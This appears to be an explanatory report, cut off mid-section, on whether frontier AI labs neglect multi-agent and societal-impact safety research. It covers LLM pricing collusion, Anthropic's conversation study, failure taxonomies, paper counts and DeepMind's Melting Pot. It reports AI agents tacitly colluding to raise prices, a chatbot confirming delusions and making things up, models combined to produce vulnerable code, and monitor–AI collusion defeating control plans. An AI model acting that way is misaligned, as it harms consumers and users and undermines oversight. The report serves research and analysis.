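# Research on multi-agent interaction and societal effects inside frontier AI companies

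## What is this research, and why do some people call it neglected?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI matter most for this subject, though Microsoft and Meta have had teams doing similar work. All of them employ people to study whether their models are safe, and most of that research examines a single model, usually before its public release. Researchers check whether the model will help somebody build a weapon and whether it misleads its testers. They also work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of whoever it works for.

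A smaller part of the research looks beyond individual models. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps, often with software tools, and multi-agent safety research aims to understand and reduce the risks that arise when agents interact. Some of these risks are absent when each agent works alone, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict them. Societal-impact research studies how AI systems affect users, groups, institutions and the economy. The agenda that Anthropic (2026) published for its in-house institute on the subject includes questions such as what happens to a population's beliefs when many of its members consult the same few models, and how anyone becomes an expert if AI takes over junior jobs.

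### A pricing experiment and 1.5 million conversations

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two competing firms each used a language model to set prices, with instructions to make as much money as it could. Each firm's agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agent received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself the round before, then set a price. The agents could communicate only through prices. Their instructions contained nothing about collusion or about the rival being a machine.

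In the study's normalised units, each item costs 1 to make. Under the study's demand curve, ordinary competition should bring the price to about 1.47 and earn each firm about 22 a round. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 a round from each. Across 42 runs, the agents quickly and consistently settled above the competitive price. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, total profits came close to the single owner's maximum. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices sell more goods, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

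The agents' notes may help explain this behaviour. Some contained plans to avoid a price war, and when the researchers added a similar sentence to an agent's notes and reran the round, the agent set a substantially higher price. The main data date from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues have since found the same pattern with the much newer GPT-5.2. Anthropic, an AI lab, has seen it too. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of three to eight profit-maximising agents that matched prices to the penny through a public listings board after the experimenters had removed every direct channel between them.

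It is less clear how much of this would happen in a real market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that similar agents priced 22% above the competitive level, but only 10% above it when they differed in patience (the weight they gave to future profit) and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, which seems at odds with Anthropic's results in groups of up to eight. Differences in model size did not break it up. Real firms differ in most of these ways, so the two-firm experiment probably overstates the danger for a typical market, but it may not for a market where every firm rents the same pricing tool from the same supplier.

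The societal example is a study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them, using software that kept the private text from the researchers. The study examined how often a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. According to Anthropic's summary, roughly one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, where the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes things up.

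A tester who read 300 of those conversations at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding even one such case. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce more than 75,000 such cases daily. User ratings would not reveal the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind. The study measures potential and mostly cannot confirm harm, because the researchers saw only the conversations, not what happened to the people afterward. But Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time.

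### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable. Later surveys and funders have adopted this taxonomy. Seven of the paper's 44 authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and one lists Anthropic. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, published the paper.

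Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. When both models were put on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without the special training.

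The taxonomy defines conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include war and the depletion of a lake by overfishing. Many such cases are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone had one, nobody could book a table. They also cite GovSim, a test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models caused the shared resource to collapse in nearly half of the cases.

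Collusion is unwelcome cooperation. The pricing agents are one example, and some German petrol stations seem to be another. Stations there began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and economists found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. Those algorithms were much cruder than today's agents.

Groups of agents can also produce effects that no single agent intended, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues call this "emergent agency" and treat it as one of seven risk factors for miscoordination, conflict and collusion, rather than as a fourth type of failure. (The other six are information gaps between agents, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, weak commitment and trust, and security holes.) They admit that this part is speculative,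 and they know of no clear case of dangerous collective agency among advanced AI agents. The nearest evidence concerns abilities and comes from an experiment in which an attacker split the job of producing vulnerable computer code between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that does not. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Because a human planned the division of labour, the experiment leaves open whether a group could acquire aims of its own.

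All of these failures can happen without any agent misbehaving. Alignment is a relation between one agent and the party it acts for, and each pricing agent served its own firm well. Neither agent acted for the customers who paid more, so testing whether each agent served its firm would have missed the harm to them. Each driving model likewise followed the rules it had learned.

Similarity between agents also causes problems. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a habit that is harmless in one agent can overload a system that a hundred of them share. Anthropic had agents queue jobs on a system with limited capacity. Asking again was sensible for any one agent, but the agents began checking the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

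### The argument over neglect

One count of the labs' safety papers found none on multi-agent safety. Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and offer two reasons: systems made of many advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and single agents already present plenty of unsolved problems. The first reason has since weakened. Groups of agents were involved in several security incidents in the year before Anderson wrote *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* in August 2026, yet he still found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents in which companies report how they tested a model.

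Another argument is that companies have more financial reason to fix problems that make agents less useful to paying customers than to fix harm that falls on outsiders or arises between their own agents and a competitor's. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is based on this reasoning: markets will deal with some of the problems, and others will "fall through the gaps". Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm are among the co-funders, so at least one lab accepts the argument enough to help pay for outside work.

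On the societal side, the worry is about slow change. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to "gradual disempowerment", a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over more and more of the work that keeps the economy and culture going, and people lose influence over both because neither depends on them any longer. This could happen without any model rebelling, and testing a single model before release would not detect the trend.

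One can argue instead that a single powerful model with the wrong aims is the greater danger, and that a lab with a limited number of safety researchers should assign them to that problem. A group of copies of a misaligned model inherits the misalignment, and nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment in even one copy. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent problem is simpler and far from solved. They also expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating. Anderson thinks the labs underestimate the chance of many agents going wrong in the same way at once, but concedes that such failures are less risky than agents deliberately scheming together.

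The disagreement is about whether progress with one model carries over to many. It may well do so for miscoordination. Conflict and collusion are harder to dismiss because they arise from the agents' incentives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents could make the outcome worse. Some of the labs' plans for controlling a single powerful model also use one AI system to check another. Those plans fail if the two systems collude, so even someone who cares only about the single model has a reason to want this research done.

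Another objection is that the work matters but should be done outside the labs. Universities and governments have economists and sociologists, and no product to protect. The pricing study supports this view, since its authors work at Harvard and Penn State and needed only model access and some research support from the labs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call does not let companies lead projects. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) indicates that governments have also begun to take an interest.

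The chatbot study supports the opposite view. Two of its four authors had academic affiliations, but nobody outside Anthropic could have run it alone, because it depended on conversations that only the company holds. In its agenda, Anthropic argues on these grounds that a lab is well placed to study AI's effects on society. It also asks what tools would let people outside the companies study real use easily, which is close to an admission that they can't at present. The case for leaving the work to universities is therefore good for experiments that anyone with access to a model can run, but much weaker when a company holds the evidence and decides who can see it.

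Many of the people who call these areas neglected work in them or fund them, so figures are more useful than their testimony, though that is no reason to disbelieve them. How much of this work do the labs publish, compared with their other safety research? Do the teams survive reorganisations and changes of strategy, and can they publish results their employer would rather not see? How much has the work influenced governments or the labs themselves?

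## How much of the labs' published safety research is it?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found no papers on multi-agent safety among 80 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers drew up 11 categories of safety research and put each paper in the one that fitted it best.

None of the 80 papers were on multi-agent safety, and none were on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. Human feedback, which means training models on people's judgements of their answers, was the largest category, with 31 papers (39%). Another 19 (24%) were on interpretability, the study of what a model is doing based on the numbers inside it. Ten papers dealt with how models cope with unusual or hostile inputs, and nine with tests for dangerous abilities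 and tendencies. The other 11 were spread across five smaller categories.

Delaney and colleagues had no category for societal-impact research. They wanted to know how companies try to build models that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, so they left out work on systems already in use and on the settings in which people use them. Their count of zero therefore covers only multi-agent research.

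### Why DeepMind's multi-agent papers are missing

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They went through the websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for titles containing certain safety terms.

Google DeepMind has published a good deal about groups of agents, including Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing whether agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues counted none of this work. They explain in a footnote that they excluded papers like these for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere, no link on DeepMind's website, or a title with no safety term, like "Melting Pot 2.0". They say their count of zero understates what the companies do.

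They also describe these papers as being about multi-agent interaction in general rather than safety in particular, which is a different explanation for the count of zero. A better search would correct the count if the first one missed the papers, but if a test of cooperation isn't safety research, zero may be about right. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems that did not describe its work in terms of safety, although Delaney and colleagues think some of it is relevant. A reader who accepts the taxonomy of miscoordination, conflict and collusion should probably count at least the tests of cooperation.

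The first version of the count also left out relevant papers because of faulty code, and Delaney and colleagues issued a corrected version in September 2024. The corrected version seems to retain an old figure in one passage, which attributes 12 of "17" interpretability papers to Anthropic, although the total is now 19.

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that even the corrected data missed about half of his team's output in the period. He was commenting on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), named after the think tank behind the count. Conmy listed three missing papers and two missing blog posts, which he considered as substantial as some Anthropic posts that the count included. He added two more papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback.

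Delaney replied that most of the missing papers matched neither search, and that adding them by hand for one company would be inconsistent. The Anthropic posts were included because Anthropic's website labels them as papers. How a company names and lists its work can therefore change its total, regardless of what research it has done.

### Recounting the 80 papers

The missing papers include five multi-agent papers with DeepMind involvement that Delaney and colleagues mention. One of them, the original Melting Pot paper, dates from 2021, before the period they studied. The other four are Melting Pot 2.0, a review of research on cooperation, a paper on norms, and a paper on developing and testing agents that learn in groups.

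| Version of the count | Multi-agent papers | All papers | Multi-agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| With the four DeepMind papers | 4 | 84 | 4.8% |
| With Conmy's five interpretability papers as well | 4 | 89 | 4.5% |
| If the search missed half of all safety papers, including these four | 4 | 160 | 2.5% |

Four papers are enough to move multi-agent safety from joint last to fifth of the 11 categories, ahead of honesty and power-seeking, which have three papers each. The rise mostly reflects how few papers the lower categories contain. The published ranking below the top four depends on differences of one or two papers, so one researcher's choice of title could reverse it.

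The top of the ranking is less likely to change. Multi-agent safety would need 19 more papers to match interpretability, and more than that if Conmy's papers were included. A full search of DeepMind's multi-agent work would probably find more than four papers, and counting every paper on cooperation between agents might give a much higher share. Under a narrower definition, which requires a paper to address a safety risk directly, "a few percent at most" is a fair reading of the evidence for 2022 to 2024, but "none" is too strong.

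### Four percent of what?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers the societal side. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were by researchers at five companies (the three labs plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, using keywords and then a language model. Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they included research on products in use.

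Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives each institution a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* has 44 authors, including seven from DeepMind and one from Anthropic, so DeepMind would get 7/44 of a paper (about 0.16) and Anthropic 1/44 (about 0.02). If the paper had 100 citations, DeepMind would get about 16 of them. A first-author rule would give the whole paper to one institution. Fractional authorship is fairer, but it gives a lab very little credit for its part in a large collaboration.

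After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk topics. They found 67 company papers (4.4%) and 217 university papers (6.1%), which they report as 4% and 6%. The table shows the five topics with the most company papers, excluding disclosure and auditing, with shares calculated from their counts.

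| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

These figures are inexact, though not by enough to change the overall result. Strauss and colleagues count 53 university papers on medicine in their table but 57 in their text. The rows for all eight topics add up to 70 company papers rather than 67, presumably because some papers match more than one topic. The paper also gives a second, lower pair of author-adjusted totals, 1,272 and 3,140, which would raise the shares to 5% and 7%.

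The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, including papers on making models more capable. The figure would be different as a share of their safety research alone.

Strauss and colleagues report what percentage of the papers matching each topic were about safety (18% for finance and 38% for behaviour, for example), which allows a rough estimate of that share. If those percentages apply equally to companies and universities, about 32 of the companies' 255 author-adjusted safety papers (roughly one in eight) dealt with one of the eight topics, compared with about 82 of the universities' 438 (nearly one in five). About 13 of the companies' 32 papers were on accuracy, and any company would want to fix a chatbot that invents facts because that is a product defect. Without those papers, the companies' share falls to about 7%. The assumption behind the estimate may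 well be wrong, but the result suggests that societal topics are a small part of the labs' safety research, though a larger one than one would infer from the 4% figure.

### What the keywords catch

The keywords are crude. Strauss and colleagues' keywords for behaviour include "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking". Reward hacking is a training problem, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, and it need not affect users. A study of people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot would not match unless its title or abstract contained one of the listed words.

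The same goes for the other topics. The listed medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about patients and their doctors could be missed. "Financial" would match a paper about training a model to read company accounts, whether or not anyone could get hurt. 82% of the finance papers were not about safety, which suggests that this happened often. No topic covers jobs and wages, except where a paper mentions hiring, although the economic effects of AI are a large part of what the labs study as societal impact.

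Strauss and colleagues got a much higher figure with another method, described in a footnote. They asked two language models which papers on testing and evaluation dealt seriously with products in use, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The share was between 15% and 35%, split about evenly between companies and universities. The models could not classify many of the papers, so this result is weak too, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

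Strauss and colleagues blame this research gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share is only about two percentage points higher than the companies' 4%. Commercial incentives may explain why companies publish relatively little on medicine and misinformation, where the universities' shares are more than twice as high. But they can't explain why hardly anybody in either group was publishing on how chatbots affect people's behaviour, where the shares are practically the same.

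One possible explanation is that universities lack the data, and Strauss and colleagues' main recommendation is to give outside researchers access. In that case, universities would like to do the research but can't, while the companies that could do it mostly don't publish it. Strauss and colleagues also suggest that the concern with existential risk spread from the companies to the universities, and the counts fit both explanations equally well.

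The labs look slightly better when measured by citations. The six company papers on behaviour had 581 citations, compared with 198 for the 16 university papers, so a few papers from a lab can shape a field. But the companies' papers are well cited on most subjects, and the shares for all eight topics together stay at about 4% and 6% when citations are counted instead of papers.

Strauss and colleagues put the safety of single agents and groups of agents in one category, and they call company work in it "notably absent". Their collection would have left out most of DeepMind's older multi-agent work anyway, because it included only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". Many of the agents in that older work learned by trial and error in simulated games, without a language model. DeepMind's largest body of multi-agent research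 therefore falls outside both counts, for different reasons.

### Has anyone counted since?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the labs' papers by topic for late 2025 or 2026. The peer-reviewed version of the Strauss study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (IEEE Access, 2026), still uses data that end in March 2025, so it misses most of the research in which language-model agents work together.

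Two counts partly answer this question. One, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers the three labs up to 2025 but does not divide safety research by topic. Finke collected 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from Google DeepMind's index of publications, and had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. The share of safety items seemed to be falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. Titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" are weak evidence of whether an item is about safety, and Finke says that a blog post and a paper are not comparable units.

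One reader also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched, so the fall may be partly an artefact of the search. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbot, which makes its safety share look small.

The most damaging objection was that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the others. Half of its publications are about safety, but only a fifth of its work is. Another lab could do the same research, publish more of its other projects, and look much less concerned about safety. So a change in the published share may reflect a change in secrecy rather than in research. This problem affects comparisons between safety research and a lab's total output more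 than comparisons between safety topics, but labs are also more secretive about some safety topics than others. For example, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back some work on defending models against attack because publishing it could help attackers.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) breaks papers down by topic but not by company. Silva and Oduro used language models to help sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. They counted 2,182 as safety research, of which 19 (0.9%) were mainly about multi-agent safety. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from systems in use, and 1.1% on data from human participants. Those two shares are low partly because Silva and Oduro deliberately adopted the narrow definition of safety in the labs' own policies and put most research on harm to people in a separate ethics class. In that class, 4.8% of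 papers drew on systems in use and 9.8% on human participants.

Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and two on control, so the 19 papers on multi-agent safety don't show that the field has neglected that subject in particular. The other subjects are central to the labs' stated concerns about catastrophic risk, and the labs often publish on them in reports and blog posts that never go to a conference. They could be publishing multi-agent research this way too. Anthropic released *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* itself, for instance, and a count of conference papers would not include it in that form.

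Arb Research's review of technical safety work in 2025 lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. The review calls these "some outputs", so they are a selection, and the share on each topic would reflect the reviewers' choices as much as the labs' priorities.

### What a lab stands to gain

Published papers don't show the research that companies keep private, so Delaney and colleagues also assessed companies' incentives to do each kind of research. They considered reputation, present or expected regulation, and whether the research makes the product more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of topic and because money might come to matter more.

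Human feedback does well on usefulness, reputation and regulation. It makes a chatbot much more helpful, keeps it from insulting customers, and may keep it from breaking laws on hate speech. Multi-agent safety clearly does well only on usefulness, because customers will want agents that can work with other agents. It does badly on reputation because it may be hard to tell whom to blame when several companies' agents cause harm together. The same uncertainty makes rules hard to write. Rival companies might also have to test their systems together, which could raise concerns under competition law.

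Incentives explain some of the pattern in the 80 papers, but they don't explain the amount of interpretability research well. Delaney and colleagues thought that this research did little for a company's reputation with customers and that its commercial benefits were indirect, yet it had the second-most papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason. If so, one lab whose leaders care about a neglected subject can produce many papers on it even when incentives would have led to very few. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests some interest in multi-agent safety among leaders at those labs.

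Nevertheless, Delaney and colleagues tentatively forecast that companies would not gain much more reason to work on multi-agent safety. They wrote that the subject would become more relevant because agents were becoming more common, but that assigning blame might remain difficult.

Two years later, the forecast looks too pessimistic about failures among a single company's agents. Delaney and colleagues mostly had in mind agents from different companies, but a lab can now run large numbers of its own agents at once. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, for example, both the agents and the queue were Anthropic's own. A company that sells such a system would lose customers over a failure of that kind, and it could fix the problem without a rival's help. Security incidents involving groups of agents have added to the reputational pressure. Google DeepMind also helped fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's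 2026 call, which again suggests that the forecast was too pessimistic.

The forecast still seems right for collusion and for conflict between different companies' agents. A shop whose pricing agent keeps prices high has no reason to complain to the agent's developer. Anderson's finding that system cards contained almost no multi-agent tests as late as August 2026 suggests that stronger incentives had not yet changed routine practice, even for labs' own agents. But labs may run tests that they leave out of system cards, so the finding doesn't show that they weren't doing the research. A new count of their papers would help settle whether output has grown, if the search covered more than the word "safety" in titles.

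## What have Google DeepMind's test environments shown about cooperation between AI agents?

Google DeepMind researchers have published studies of cooperation between AI agents since at least 2017, though the counts of safety papers missed most of them because of their search methods. Many of these studies are about social dilemmas. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly) without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

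| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The other player faces the same choice, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Game theorists call the payoff for mutual cooperation R (the reward, here 3) and the payoff for mutual defection P (the punishment, 1). A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation, 4), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

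- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited.
- T > R or P > S, so a player has at least one reason to defect.

Players have a reason to defect out of greed if T > R and out of fear if P > S. Both are true in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, another classic game, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets only 3, so players have no reason to defect out of greed. But a player who cooperates alone gets 0, so one who doesn't trust the other player will defect out of fear.

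### Apples and wolves

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single act. Preserving a fishery or sharing a road takes many small decisions, and those involved may have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues therefore extended the definition of a social dilemma to games with many steps, which they call sequential social dilemmas. In these games, the labels "cooperative" and "selfish" apply to an agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action based on what it sees. The agent's payoff is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. Under the study's default setting, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

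To check whether such a game was a social dilemma, the researchers trained agents in different settings and sorted the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors by their behavior. They then paired these policies in every combination and used the average rewards as R, P, S and T, which they could test against the four conditions.

In Gathering, one of DeepMind's games, two agents collect apples that are worth one point each and grow back after a while. An agent can also hit its rival twice with a beam to remove it from the game for a time, which earns no points directly but leaves all the apples to the attacker. The agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps.

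The agents learned to use the beam often when apples grew back slowly, and they were also more aggressive when a hit removed the rival for longer. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. At the highest levels of abundance, a single agent couldn't pick apples as fast as they grew, so removing its rival had no benefit.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger. Some learned to find each other before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

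Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the neural network that controlled each agent, which they describe as a rough equivalent of its cognitive capacity. Larger networks made agents more selfish in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because they made agents better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone.

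This is a good reason to doubt that agents will cooperate more as they become more capable. The effect of greater capability may depend on whether cooperating or cheating takes more skill in the situation, which a payoff table doesn't show. Both games could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who looked only at the tables would have expected similar behaviour in both. However, the study had only two games, and its agents were tiny by today's standards, with two layers of 32 artificial neurons by default. The study shows that greater capacity can make agents more selfish, but not how often this happens.

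### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack learned with a partner, and agents like these can become so used to their partners that they do badly with anyone else. A company that makes self-driving cars has this problem in a serious form. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and other companies' cars, or most of the traffic. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use this example to explain why agents need tests with strangers. Melting Pot works like this:

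1. The designers build a game environment, or "substrate", which consists of a map, objects and rules.
2. Whoever wants to test a training method uses it to train a group of agents in that environment, for as long as they like. This is the focal population.
3. The designers separately train a background population of bots with particular habits. In a game called Clean Up, for example, one bot cleans a shared river only if other players are cleaning too. The focal agents never meet the bots during training.
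4. The test puts focal agents and bots into the same game. An environment combined with a particular set of bots is a "scenario". The focal agents are in the majority in some scenarios and are visitors among the bots in others.
5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents, leaving out the bots. The designers rescale it so that 0 usually matches an agent that acts at random and 1 usually matches an agent trained on that very test.

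The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 environments and about 85 scenarios, with two to 16 players per game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 environments and more than 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles.

Leibo and colleagues tested three training methods in 2021. They also trained "prosocial" versions of the agents, which shared rewards with the other players during training and so learned to maximise the group's total. The table shows the average reward per agent for OPRE, a method designed for groups of agents, in an eight-player version of Stag Hunt.

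| Agents under test | With training partners | First scenario | Second scenario | Third scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 40.4 |
| Prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Trained on the test itself | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 |

The prosocial agents earned about 40% more than the self-interested ones in the first column, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose them. Among the strangers in the second scenario, however, they earned less than a tenth as much as the self-interested agents and hardly more than agents that acted at random. Their rescaled score was about 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the self-interested agents. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to protect themselves against agents that didn't cooperate.

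Self-interested agents also did badly in some games. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in a patch once an agent has picked the last one. In the open version, self-interested agents earned about 16 each with their training partners, while agents that acted at random earned 30, because the self-interested agents had become good enough at picking apples to use up the patches. Prosocial agents earned between 51 and 66. In Clean Up, some agents have to stop picking berries and clean the river to keep the berries growing, and only the prosocial agents learned to do this. All three kinds of self-interested agents earned nothing with their training partners.

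Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to be generous or selfish depending on which other agents it is with. None of the agents they tested could do this across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues found the same in the larger version, where agents did little better than chance in several groups of games. In one cooking scenario, an agent that acted at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

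### Does a high score mean cooperation?

The main score counts only what the agents under test earn, so an agent can score very well by taking advantage of trusting strangers, even though the score is meant to measure cooperation. The designers knew this and suggested also measuring what happens to the strangers, which are bots. When Leibo and colleagues did so, the bots were better off on average with prosocial agents, even though those agents usually had lower scores themselves. The main score is therefore more useful for judging whether an agent can look after itself than for judging how it affects others.

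Rescaling can also make scores misleading. In a game called Coins, none of the trained agents learned to cooperate, but their scores looked good because the random agent they were compared with did so badly. Agapiou and colleagues noticed this only because they watched the agents play.

Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on Melting Pot, and the organisers tested their final entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later estimated each entry's social abilities from its results. For instance, an entry that does well except when a scenario calls for following a convention is probably poor at following conventions. The top entries tended to do well in scenarios that needed no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better at cooperating. The winner had reportedly used rules written in advance for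 particular games.

The estimates depend on the researchers' own labels for what each scenario demands, and the researchers say those labels need work. Still, the contest's winner may not have needed to cooperate, which is a serious flaw in a test of cooperation. Joel Leibo, who led the development of Melting Pot, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from the people who built the test.

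Researchers still use Melting Pot. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built a faster set of sequential social dilemmas because older ones like Melting Pot take so much computing power to run. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests a new training method with three of Melting Pot's bots as unfamiliar partners in a mining game. Melting Pot doesn't cover language, though, and most agents companies now sell are built on language models.

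### From a research agenda to a charity

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), published seven months before the first Melting Pot paper, called for training environments in which cooperation is necessary, difficult and measurable. Seven of its eight authors, including Leibo, worked at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, was at the University of Oxford.

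The paper argues that AI researchers had concentrated on making individual systems more intelligent and should also study how people and machines can find ways to make each other better off. It divides the skills needed for this into four groups and illustrates them with self-driving cars. A car has to understand what other drivers want and know, and it has to communicate, for example by warning the cars behind it about debris. It also has to make commitments that others can believe. One car might let another into its lane only if the second car commits to moving on instead of staying there. Finally, drivers need institutions, such as congestion charges, that make cooperation easier.

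Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that these skills can also cause harm. Agents that cooperate well can use that ability to exclude others, and the ability to make a believable promise is closely related to the ability to make a believable threat.

The paper was written for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, and its abstract links to a website for continuing the discussion. That site became the website of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 and whose board has included Dafoe and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest to test how well language-model agents cooperate.

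### A simulated strike

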